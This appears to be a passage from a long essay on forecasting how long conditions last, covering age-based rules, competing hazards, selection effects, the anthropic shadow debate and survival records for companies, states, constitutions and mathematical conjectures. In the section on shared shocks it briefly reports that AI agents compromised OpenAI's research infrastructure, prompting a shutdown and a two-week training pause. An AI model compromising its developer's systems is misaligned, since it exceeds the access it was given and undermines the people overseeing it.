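A company's promise to run tests can end in several ways. Suppose the annual hazard is 0.10 for the company withdrawing it, 0.05 for the company failing or being bought by someone who drops it, and 0.15 for a law replacing it. If the causes act independently, their hazards add up to 0.30 a year, and the chance that the promise survives two years is e^(−0.6), or 55%. If it ends, there is a 50% chance that a law replaced it, because 0.15 is half of 0.30. A regulator who wants the tests to continue may not mind that ending. If she counts only the other two causes, the chance that neither occurs within two years is 74%.

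Applying the basic rule separately to each cause gives inconsistent forecasts, as does applying it to each of Weatherson's plays and to the pair. A two-year-old promise would get a 50% chance of surviving each cause for two more years, and so a 12.5% chance of surviving all three. Dividing the withdrawals into two kinds would halve the forecast to 6.25%, although nothing about the promise had changed.

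How long a condition has lasted is evidence only about the risks it faced throughout that time. If a legislature took up the bill last month, the promise has survived two years of commercial pressure but only one month of risk from the law. The forecaster can use the two years to estimate the risk from commercial pressure and add a separate estimate for the bill.

### Shared shocks

One event can also end many conditions at once. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs relied on. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for deployment. A forecaster who treated the training runs as independent would have thought it almost impossible for them to stop at the same time.

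For a group of promises, a shared shock makes both extremes, all lasting and all ending, more likely. Suppose each of five companies has a total hazard of 0.2 a year. The table's middle column treats the companies as independent. In the last column, half of each company's hazard comes from a single shock, such as a change of government, that would end all five promises.

| Over the next two years | All hazards independent | Half from a shared shock |
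|---|---|---|
| One particular company keeps its promise | 67% | 67% |
| All five keep it | 14% | 30% |
| At least one keeps it | 99.6% | 82% |

Both columns give the same forecast for each company, so a good record of single-company forecasts wouldn't show which column was right. A regulator who needs at least one company to keep testing faces an 18% risk that none will, compared with 0.4% under the independent calculation. Five companies that have each kept a promise for two years provide ten company-years of evidence about their separate hazards, but only two years of evidence about the shared one.

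### The case for starting from age

A forecaster who replaces age with a model of causes has to estimate a hazard for each cause, and hazards are hard to estimate from short records. If companies have ended ten promises of some kind in 50 company-years, the average hazard is 0.2 a year, but with so few endings the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.37. The chance of a promise lasting two more years could then be anywhere from 48% to 83%. Dividing the ten endings among three causes makes each estimate worse. The forecaster may end up guessing most of the numbers, and the total will look more precise than the guesses justify.

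Growth rates can also mislead, even though they seem more reliable. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of new AI chips was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An effort clock based on the 2023 rate would have given a condition a 3% chance of lasting two more years, compared with 16% at the later rate.

In recent models of whether AI progress will speed itself up, the answer can depend heavily on one uncertain input. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was about 9% per unit of capability, below the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they thought it was getting stronger. Six weeks later, Tadepalli found that his best estimates met both of his conditions for an eventual acceleration, but one only barely. That condition requires a return above 1,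 and he estimated 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The acceleration happened in 49% of his simulations, and existing estimates of the most important input differed by a factor of ten. Both papers report their uncertainty, but a forecaster who took only the best estimate from either would get a confident answer about the future value of g, and the two answers could easily be opposite.

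Ord considers the age a good starting estimate when a forecaster has little other information, but thinks it may become less accurate than the alternatives as she learns more. In practice, she can start from the age and a pseudo-age, then adjust for facts she can name and date, such as an expiry date or a bill before a legislature, but not for a vague feeling that things are speeding up.

She can also use a causal model alongside the age-only rule and update the weight she gives each, as with the marketing pledges and safety codes. With equal weights on the basic rule and on an effort clock with fivefold growth, a two-year-old condition has a 27% chance of lasting two more years. If it lasts that long, the weight on the effort clock drops from 50% to 7%.

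## Why the conditions we ask about are not a random sample

A forecaster who starts from a condition's age should also consider why she is asking about it now. The delta-t rule assumes that the moment of asking is unrelated to how much of the condition's life has passed. That was plausible for Gott, who saw the Berlin Wall because he was on holiday. It is less plausible for a legislator who asks about a company's safety promise after hearing that the company may drop it.

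Monton and Kierland report that Sober treats the assumption as an empirical claim that needs evidence. They describe how it could fail even in their geyser park. If most of the geysers started at about the same time, millions of years ago, and nearly all geysers last about that long, visitors will often see an ancient one stop.

### Questions that come late

People tend to ask whether something will last when it seems threatened. Suppose the chance that someone asks about a promise is proportional to the share of its life already past, so people are four times as likely to ask when 80% has passed as when 20% has. The share past when someone asks is then below x with probability x², instead of x as in the delta-t rule, so a promise of age T has a (T/(T + t))² chance of lasting t longer. This is the general formula with k = 2, and its median remaining duration is 41% of the age.

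The table gives the results for a two-year-old promise under four patterns of asking.

| When people ask | Chance of 2 more years | Median remaining duration |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often throughout its life | 50% | 2 years |
| More often in proportion to the share of life past | 25% | 10 months |
| Evenly, but nine times as often in the last tenth of its life | 28% | 2.7 months |
| Most often at the start, falling steadily to zero at the end | 75% | 4.8 years |

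When we ask about a condition late in its life, the basic rule overestimates how much longer it will continue. The last pattern makes the rule underestimate this, and it may apply to promises that get most of their press coverage on the day a company announces them.

A forecaster who knows what prompted the question should use that knowledge. If a newspaper has reported that the company's board will vote on the promise next month, she should estimate how the board will vote. If she then lowered her forecast because questions tend to come late in a condition's life, she would be counting the same warning twice. The correction is more useful to someone who has a list of questions but doesn't know why anyone asked them.

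### How often nothing changes

Forecasting platforms, where people predict future events, prefer questions whose answers are in doubt. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI system that screens such questions. Under these instructions, a good question must have "high entropy", meaning that its answer isn't almost certainly true or false. A question about a promise that everyone expects a company to keep would fail this test. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports 2,821 markets that track risks, such as bank failures and military strikes, on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket. Geopolitical risk was the largest category.

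Even so, most of the conditions people ask about last past the question's deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, examined 2,005 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They sorted the questions by hand and found 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. The event happened in 25.8% of these cases, so about three quarters of the conditions lasted until the deadline.

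Hoga and Lehmann included only questions whose deadlines had passed by August 2024, when they collected the data. Questions with later deadlines would usually have been answered by then only if the event had already happened, so including them would have made change look more common than it is.

The sample in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) may have this problem. It contains 200 questions from ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters that draws on several platforms. All 200 had answers by April 10, 2026, but about three in five of the questions from the same dates did not. Yes was the answer to 12% of the 200 questions. The share was 11% on Polymarket, 15% on Metaculus and 18% on Manifold, another prediction market. In a separate set of 113 Metaculus questions from spring 2025, 22% of the answers were yes. But a yes doesn't always mean change. One question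 asked whether a state of emergency would be in effect in Samoa on a given day.

These figures don't show whether people tend to ask about conditions that are close to ending. Question writers choose the deadlines, and a short deadline makes "no change" likely even for a condition near its end. Under the basic rule, a condition about three times as old as the question's window is long has a 26% chance of ending within that window. If the conditions on Metaculus were typically older than that relative to their windows, they ended more often than the rule implies, as we would expect if people asked mainly about threatened conditions. To check this, a researcher would need the conditions' ages and, ideally, the outcomes of similar conditions that nobody asked about.

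Forecasters on Metaculus also expected more change than occurred, with a mean forecast of 37% for the 798 events. Hoga and Lehmann blame the scoring, because forecasters get points soon after an event happens but must wait for the deadline if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and a forecaster values early points 50% more than late ones. Under a standard scoring rule based on squared errors, her best forecast is 36%.

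The raw averages only modestly support this explanation, because forecasters also overestimated events with scheduled dates, giving them an average probability of 38% when 31% happened. The 202 forecasters whom Hoga and Lehmann studied in detail provide better evidence. When they said 25%, the event happened 23% of the time if it had a scheduled date and 17% if it didn't. Platform forecasts therefore probably underestimate somewhat how long a condition will last.

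Researchers who reuse platform questions often filter them again, commonly by keeping only those that attracted many forecasters (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). On Manifold this removes personal questions such as "Will I lift weights today?", but also many reasonable questions that resolve quickly, so the remaining data are a poor guide to conditions that last only days.

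### Attention at the height of a trend

In May 2026, an essay applied Lindy's rule to AI progress. In the long online discussion that followed, one reader objected that more and more people notice a trend until it peaks, so a typical person first hears of it near the end. If so, the delta-t rule would make newcomers' forecasts too long.

Suppose the number of people who first hear of a trend doubles every year until the trend ends. About half of all the people who ever hear of it do so in its final year, whether it lasts five years or twenty. So it is wrong to assume that these people first hear of the trend at a random point in its life.

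The objection is weaker once the forecaster knows the trend's age and has a prior on lifetimes. Suppose half of all trends last five years and half last ten, and the number of newcomers to each trend doubles every year. In the fourth year, both kinds attract the same number of newcomers, so someone who arrives then is equally likely to have found either kind, just as she would be if attention had never grown. If growth in attention depends only on the trend's age, it cancels out, and the forecast is again S(T + t)/S(T). Attention changes the forecast only if it rises because the trend is near its end.

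That can happen with a fad, which ends when there is nobody left to join. It's less clear for a trend in AI capability, which researchers measure with tests and which could continue after public interest peaks. Attention may even prolong such a trend by attracting money and researchers. The objection is more convincing for a boom in AI share prices, which needs new buyers.

### Forgotten and notorious cases

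Selection also affects the past cases in a reference class. Conditions that ended quickly are easy to forget, which makes lifetimes look longer than they were. Among the ten invented promises, A and B each lasted six months. If nobody remembers them, the share that lasted beyond two years rises from 60% to 75%. The chance that a two-year-old promise lasts two more years stays at 67%, because A and B both ended before two years.

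Forecasts for older promises also change if, at every age, promises that last longer are more likely to be recorded. If the chance that someone records a promise is proportional to how long it lasted, counting J as twelve years, the forecast for the two-year-old promise rises from 67% to 86%.

We can avoid this bias by choosing the cases before knowing how they turned out. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he could have found such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all had reached 100, he would have good evidence. To study how long promises last, we would list every company that signed a pledge on a given day and follow all of them.

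Some records contain only the cases that somebody uncovered. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us …?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) studies this problem for cartels, which are secret agreements between firms to keep prices high. A long-lived cartel gives the authorities more time to find it, but discovery also ends it early. If every cartel faced the same constant risks of collapse and discovery, the discovered ones would last as long on average as those that collapsed unseen. Any bias therefore depends on how cartels differ, and its direction isn't obvious. The same problem arises with promises that companies break in secret.

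Broken promises that become public tend to get more coverage than kept ones, which makes promises look less durable. In *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled promises*, Müller (2020) analyzed over 430,000 statements about political promises that 22 British, Irish, Canadian and Australian newspapers had printed from 1979 to 2017. The newspapers reported broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones. Two British tabloids, The Sun and the Daily Mirror, reported them 3.5 to 4 times as often.

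These ratios understate the imbalance if politicians keep most of their promises, as Müller says earlier research usually finds. If they kept 70 of every 100, the average broken promise would get about five times as much coverage as the average kept one. Readers may well base their impression of politicians on this coverage. In a German survey by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a policy foundation, 47% of voters thought the parties had fulfilled only a small part of their promises or hardly any, and 11% thought they had fulfilled a large part or nearly all. The foundation concluded that most voters underestimate the parties, but we can't tell from the survey how much of this comes from newspapers.

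Suppose companies made 100 AI safety promises two years ago and have kept 80. A journalist's database includes all 20 broken promises but only one in four of the kept ones, so it holds 20 of each. A forecaster who relied on it would put the chance of a promise lasting two years at 50% instead of 80%. She can't count on forgotten failures to offset this error, because people mostly forget obscure promises, while the broken promises they remember are mostly famous.

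### When nobody would be left to record the ending

Selection is most extreme for a condition whose end would leave no observers. Anyone who checks whether humanity has died out will find that it hasn't, however dangerous the past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes catastrophes look rarer than they are. The title refers to the catastrophes that people could never find in their own past, because nobody would have been alive to find them.

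Their simplest model covers a single period. A catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. For someone alive afterwards, the chance that it happened is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that an estimate from the historical record would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events certain to kill everyone, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply the argument to hazards, such as asteroid impacts, that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom had similarly argued that life's survival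 for nearly four billion years doesn't show that such catastrophes are rare.

Thomas disagrees. He argues that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. Long survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, and he thinks the earlier argument leaves this evidence out.

The table shows how much difference this makes for a hypothetical record of eleven periods containing one eruption, again with Q at 0.1. It compares an eruption rate of 1/2 per period with a rate of 1/11.

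| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Rate favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| The record has one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The factor of 5.5 comes only from the second row. If the rate were 1/2, people who survived would typically find about one eruption in eleven periods. But at that rate hardly anyone would survive, and the first row far outweighs the second. The combined odds are 72 to 1, the same as they would be if eruptions were harmless.

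Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads, and whose dog has a known chance of barking at each head. Once he has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin. In the same way, once people have counted the eruptions, knowing that none was fatal doesn't help them estimate how often eruptions happen. Thomas sees no reason for someone on Earth to reach a different estimate from an observer on Mars who has the same record but is safe from Earth's volcanoes. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had made a similar point about a planet where the color of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. People there learn nothing from the color that isn't already in the historical record.

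Thomas's argument requires a person to match her beliefs to the known chances after she learns who she is, rather than before. This step is open to dispute, and Thomas expects disagreement. If she doesn't yet know who she is, she is ten times as likely to be a given person in a world of ten people as in a world of a hundred, so learning her identity favors worlds with few people. If she matches her beliefs to the known chances before learning it, she will afterwards think early extinction more likely than those chances imply. But the same choice arises for any coin flip that affects how many people will live, so it isn't specific to past catastrophes.

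The dispute matters for forecasts from age because humanity's own age is such a record. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who took our species to be about 200,000 years old. That age supports a natural extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a rate of 1 in 14,000. They worried that a species might need a long time to produce anyone able to study its past. If it needed the whole 200,000 years, then under their adjusted calculation, humanity's survival would be no evidence about the extinction rate. Thomas replies that surviving long enough to reach that stage is also evidence, and that including it gives the original estimate again.

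Among conditions in AI, the anthropic shadow could apply only to the absence of a catastrophe that would leave nobody to record it. If Thomas is right, each year without such a catastrophe is ordinary evidence that the risk is low, but a few years are very little evidence. The chance of three years without one is 97% if the hazard is 0.01 a year and 74% if it is 0.1, so three such years favor the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Years without a catastrophe from weaker AI systems may also be weak evidence about the risk from stronger ones. A forecaster therefore has good reason to distrust such a short record without appealing to the anthropic shadow.

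*Anthropic shadow geopolitics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to the future. It forecasts that by the early 2030s a disaster short of extinction, most likely AI-linked bioterrorism or a war between the United States and China, will delay AGI by years or decades. Such a disaster is possible, but humanity's survival so far is no reason to expect one, because it is evidence about past dangers, not those of the 2030s.

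Shortages, promises and capability plateaus don't have this problem. When a memory shortage ends, buyers are still there to notice the lower prices, and when a company drops a promise, journalists can report it. Even a severe AI accident would leave a usable record if most people survived it.

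## What records of real durations show

People can record the date when a shortage ends or a company drops a promise, so a forecaster can check the age-only rules against what happened. Researchers have collected suitable records for plays, companies, governments and constitutions, but a rule can pass an easy test on them and still be of little use.

### How to score a forecast of duration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many cases, sorted by age, because Gott's rule can be right for a whole collection and wrong for most of the ages in it. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A better forecaster is sharper, meaning that she gives narrower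 ranges and is still right as often as she said she would be.

A proper scoring rule rewards both qualities with one number, and a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. The most common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose half of all companies of some kind disappear every ten years, whatever their age. The table compares the basic rule, T/(T + t), with a forecaster who knows this and always says 50%.

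| Age of the company | Basic rule's chance of 10 more years | Basic rule's average score | Average score for saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 years | 80% | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Statisticians often score a forecast that covers every possible duration by the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual duration. This score can also be used for censored cases. If a company is still trading when the record closes, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to its lasting at least that long. Dropping such cases would favor forecasters who expect short durations.

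A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline for an age-only rule is a constant hazard estimated from earlier cases of the same kind, because it ignores age. If the age-only rule doesn't predict more accurately than this baseline, the forecaster would have done better to look up how long such things usually last.

### Gott's shows and world leaders

Gott began his best-known tests on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article. He took the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway and gave each a 95% range for how much longer it would run, from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their ranges according to Ord. A 95% range should miss about two cases in 42, and the chance of no misses was about 12% if the shows were independent, so the result is good but not surprising.

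The second test covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. By 2007, Gott put the success rate at 94.55%, with one case undecided, assuming that nobody still in office would serve past the age of 100. That is 295 successes out of 312, or 17 misses, when the rule predicts about 16.

Both results agree closely with the rule, but that would have been hard to avoid because the upper end of each range is 1,521 times the lower end. A leader who had been in office for ten years would have counted as a miss only by leaving within about three months or staying for more than 390 years. A show could have exceeded its upper limit by 2016 only if it had been open for less than about seven months in May 1993.

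Coverage close to 95% also follows almost automatically from choosing the sample without regard to age, as Caves showed. If shows had a constant hazard and opened at a steady pace, a forecaster who knew the hazard could give every show the same, much narrower 95% range, with an upper end only 146 times the lower, and be right just as often as Gott.

The logarithmic score would quickly separate these two forecasters. In such a population, the forecaster who knew the hazard would typically put about 1.5 times as much probability density on the actual closing date as Gott's rule does. Over 44 shows, that advantage would multiply to odds of more than 100 million to one in her favor, although both would report the same success rate. Real shows probably don't have a constant hazard, and a forecaster would have to estimate it from earlier seasons. But we can't tell from Gott's success rates whether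 she would have outscored his rule.

Caves uses two examples from baseball to compare the rule with a model that gives every team an equal chance of winning the World Series each year. In 1996, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won in 1917, would win again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. The rule had given them a 10% chance of winning by then, and the equal-chance model 26%. In 2008, Caves considered the Chicago Cubs, who hadn't won since 1908. The rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title, and the equal-chance model 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016, after the rule had given them an 8% chance of winning by then and the equal-chance model 26%. Together, the two wins favor the equal-chance model by about eight to one. This evidence is modest, and it comes from two famous losing streaks rather than a sample of teams.

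### Companies

Survival studies test the rules more directly. The basic rule implies that the hazard halves whenever the age doubles. With enough recorded lifetimes, a researcher can check whether that pattern or a constant hazard fits the data better.

The largest of these studies supports a constant hazard. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. A company's life began when it first reported sales in a financial database and ended when it stopped reporting them. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the endings, and bankruptcies and liquidations for only 8%. The hazard was roughly the same at every age, in every sector and for different causes of death, except that fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant hazard implies.

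About a quarter of the companies were already trading in 1950 or still trading in 2009. Daepp and colleagues estimated a half-life of 7 years without these companies, and 10.5 to 12 years, depending on the method, when they included them as censored cases. A forecaster who used only the companies that started and stopped trading between those years would have expected the typical company to disappear years too early.

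A constant hazard fits the oldest companies less well. To match the data, Daepp and colleagues used a survival curve that levels off with 7.5% of the companies still alive. Taken literally, this curve implies a hazard of 6.8% a year for a newly listed company, 5.5% at age 20 and 2.9% at age 40. This decline is much slower than the basic rule requires, and it depends on the small number of companies that lasted longest.

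Very old companies provide similar evidence. Daepp and colleagues extrapolated from a hazard of 10% a year and calculated that, out of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would last a century and none would last two. At the 5.8% hazard they estimated when they included censored cases, about 900 would last two centuries. But no constant hazard near these values could explain Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company that operated from 578 until its liquidation in 2006. Some companies must face a much lower hazard than the rest, so the hazard of the whole group should eventually fall as the higher-hazard companies disappear.

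Other studies of businesses, which Daepp and colleagues review, disagree about whether the risk of closing rises or falls with age. Young factories in the United States and young newspapers in Ireland and Argentina closed more often than old ones. West German businesses had a low risk at first, apparently because they could draw on their starting capital, and a higher risk as it ran out. Some researchers expect the risk to rise later in life, as companies accumulate rules or the market moves away from what they do well. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of start date. A company that joins a stock exchange has usually survived its most dangerous years already, and the sale of shares gives it new money. Studies that measure age from the listing therefore miss early closures that they would count if they measured from the founding.

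### Empires and states

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, found a constant hazard for 41 ancient empires, with a mean lifetime of 220 years. In his data, which Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints, empires ended at a rate of 0.5 per empire-century in their first century, 0.4 in their second, 0.5 in their third and fourth together, and 0.4 after that. These rates are as close to constant as anyone could expect with so few empires. Anders Sandberg reached the same conclusion from other sets of civilizations in a draft of his book, according to *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*.

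However, the hazard in Arbesman's data is far from constant within the first century. Only two of the 41 empires ended in their first fifty years, and 16 ended in the next fifty. At the average hazard for the whole sample, eight or nine would have ended in the first fifty. New empires may really have been safer. Historians may also rarely call a realm an empire unless it lasts a few generations, in which case the quick failures are missing from the list.

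A larger study, described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), found a longer period of rising risk. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off, which allowed a few states to last much longer than usual. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early civilizations of the Americas. An adult human's risk of death, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, which is why so few people live past 100.

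Scheffer and colleagues found the same shape in a second database of 291 societies, as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) explains. The dates are uncertain. Constantinople fell to crusaders in 1204 and to the Ottomans in 1453, and either could count as the end of the Byzantine state. An ending could also range from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and most of the population. The researchers used ranges of dates to allow for this. Errors of a few decades could easily make the estimated hazard for young states less accurate, but they are less likely to create a two-hundred-year rise.

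Based on Arbesman's result, a forecaster in 1000 BC would ignore a state's age, but based on Scheffer's, the forecaster would expect a state that had lasted 150 years to have less time left than one that had lasted 20. Neither result supports T/(T + t), which implies more than seven times as much remaining time for the older state.

### Constitutions, marriages and rulers

A constitution is more like a company's promise than an empire is, because it is a written commitment that its makers can withdraw. In an early draft titled *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) counted 736 national constitutions since 1789, with a mean life of 15 years and a median of eight. They measured each constitution's life from the day it took effect to its suspension or formal replacement. They also noted cases where the label "amendment" or "new constitution" was misleading.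 South Korea completely rewrote its constitution several times by amending it, while other countries made small changes and announced a new document.

The draft found the hazard highest when constitutions were in their early forties, with a second peak at about 140 years based on very few cases. The curve had changed by the time the book was finished. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), written by a co-author of the book, reports that the hazard rises to 27 endings per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15, then declines to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. If these figures are right, the hazard falls by about a quarter while the age more than triples, whereas under the basic rule it would fall by 70%. The general formula can reproduce the slower decline with a pseudo-age of about 85 years and an exponent of about 2.7.

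These numbers need some caution. According to the University of Illinois's description of *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years, but the Cambridge University Press description gives the figure as nine. Neither fits a hazard that never exceeds 27 per 1,000, because half would then last more than 25 years. Countries also differ widely. The Dominican Republic and Haiti together produced almost a tenth of the constitutions in the draft, while the typical constitution in Western Europe lasted 32 years. Mixing such countries could by itself produce a falling hazard, because the more fragile constitutions tend to end first.

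The I-CONnect article's comparison with marriage uses Norwegian records. Roughly one couple in 1,000 divorced in each of the first two years. For couples who married in 1980, the rate then rose to 22 per 1,000 in the sixth year before gradually declining. Gott's formula gives a couple married for one year an even chance of separating during the second year, so Monton and Kierland were right to doubt the formula for newlyweds.

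Rulers provide the clearest cases of both a falling hazard and a constant one. Bienen and van de Walle (1989) found in *Time and Power in Africa* that African leaders' risk of losing power declined the longer they had ruled, and that time in office predicted survival better than any other variable they tried. Differences between countries and leaders had little effect. Age-only rules depend on this pattern, which arises here in a system of personal rule, where a leader who survives the first years can remove rivals and place allies. The pattern may also arise because leaders differed in ways that nobody measured, and the more vulnerable ones lost power early.

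Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor in the second year of his reign had about the same chance of ruling for another decade as one in his thirtieth. This is odd, because one would expect the rate to rise as emperors aged.

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that, within one broad kind of organism, a group's chance of extinction doesn't depend on how long it has existed. For individual animals, the way the risk of death changes with age varies more. Ord notes that for many insects, rodents and frogs, the risk falls over much of their lives, since most die young.

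| Condition | Sample | How the hazard changes with age | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 26,561 in North America | Low at first, then roughly constant, perhaps falling at great ages | Half-life of 10.5 to 12 years |
| Ancient empire | 41 | Low for fifty years, then roughly constant | Mean of 220 years |
| Premodern state | 324 | Rises for two centuries, then constant | About 200 years |
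| National constitution | 736 in the early draft | Rises to age 15, then falls slowly | Median of 8 to 19 years |
| Norwegian marriage | Couples who married in 1980 | Rises to the sixth year, then falls | Most do not end in divorce |
| Chinese emperor's reign | Emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE | Constant | Half-life of 10 years |
| African leader's rule | Leaders up to the 1980s | Falls | Varies widely |

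Most conditions in this table do not have a hazard that falls throughout life, and several are least likely to end when they are new. The basic rule is therefore least accurate for young conditions, in practice as well as in theory. It gives any two-year-old condition a 50% chance of lasting two more years, but the records imply about 88% for a listed company, 87% for an emperor, and between 84% and 95% for a constitution, depending on which published figure is used.

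The rule does better at older ages. It gives a twenty-year-old company a 50% chance of lasting another twenty years, compared with 27% under a constant hazard with a half-life of 10.5 years and 43% under the curve that levels off. Adding a pseudo-age of roughly the typical lifetime would remove most of the error at young ages while only slightly changing the forecasts for old conditions.

These classes may make young conditions look more durable than they are, though, because their members were screened before being counted. A constitution has to pass through an assembly or a referendum before it takes effect, and a company has to qualify for a stock exchange before it is listed. Before applying such records to a promise in a company's press release, a forecaster would need to know how many similar promises disappeared before anyone listed them.

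### A forecast for 206 conjectures

All these studies looked back at lifetimes that had mostly ended. In January 2023, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, set up a test whose answers nobody yet knew. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs in practice* lists 206 open mathematical conjectures, the year each was first posed, and the probabilities that Laplace's rule gave for their resolution.

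He took the conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. When two problems were equivalent, he used the older version, and he estimated unclear dates. He left out conjectures without a substantial article, because finding out when they began or whether someone had solved them would have been too hard, and he skipped many of the conjectures about prime numbers. If any of the 206 turned out to have been solved before the test started, he would remove it rather than count it as a success.

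Each calendar year counts as a trial, so a conjecture that has been open for n years has an m/(n + m + 1) chance of being solved within m years. For a conjecture posed in 1970, this gives about 5% over three years. Sempere then simulated the whole list 10,000 times to estimate how many conjectures would be solved. The averages below come from the code he published with the test, which starts the forecast period in late 2022.

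| Period | Average number solved | 90% range | 98% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| 5 years | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| 10 years | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

Sempere also said beforehand that he would become more skeptical of using Laplace's rule in arbitrary fields if the number solved fell outside the 99% range. The widest range he published was 98%, so a result just outside it could still fall within the 99% range. If the rule failed, he would look for a number of imaginary extra trials that made it fit the first three years, then test whether the same number also worked for five and ten. Testing the later years is sensible because almost any rule can be made to fit one count after the fact.

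AI Impacts, a research group, had already collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and found that their survival fitted a constant chance of being solved each year, about 1 in 170, which gives a half-life of about 117 years. Davidson used this rate for one of his reference classes. Applied to Sempere's 206 conjectures, it predicts about 3.6 solutions in three years, 6 in five and 12 in ten, roughly a third of the numbers from Laplace's rule.

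Unlike Gott's tests, this test can separate the constant hazard from Laplace's rule, given enough time. The two forecasts are hard to separate after three years, because a count of four or five would be unremarkable under the constant hazard and still inside the 98% range for Laplace's rule. After ten years, their likely ranges hardly overlap. A low count would be a reason to repair Laplace's rule rather than abandon it, because adding a pseudo-age of about a century would bring its forecast close to that of the constant hazard.

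Both forecasts are weakened by the fact that Wikipedia is more likely to have an article on a conjecture that went unproved for decades than on one proved within a month. This matters less for Sempere's test, which follows a fixed list forward in time, than for the AI Impacts estimate, which is retrospective.

Sempere also calculated his ranges as if the conjectures were independent. But one new technique can settle several related problems, and a change in how mathematicians work can affect all 206 at once, so the true uncertainty was wider than his simulation showed. In that sense, the test is closer to one observation than to 206, and showing whether the rule works in general would take a similar list from another period or field.

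### What AI did to the conjectures in 2026

A change of this kind came before the five-year check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

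At AI Impacts' rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 open problems in a year. Laplace's rule would predict about 71 if the problems were typically about 54 years old, which is roughly what Sempere's averages imply for his list. Both figures are well below the 372 problems on which one release reported results.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. The 372 include problems that the model made progress on but didn't solve, and those are still open. Many open problems are also obscure, and some had probably stayed open because few people had tried them, whereas the conjectures with long Wikipedia articles had attracted generations of mathematicians. But even if only a quarter of the 372 were full solutions, a single model would have solved more of these problems in one project than either forecast implied the whole profession would solve in a year.

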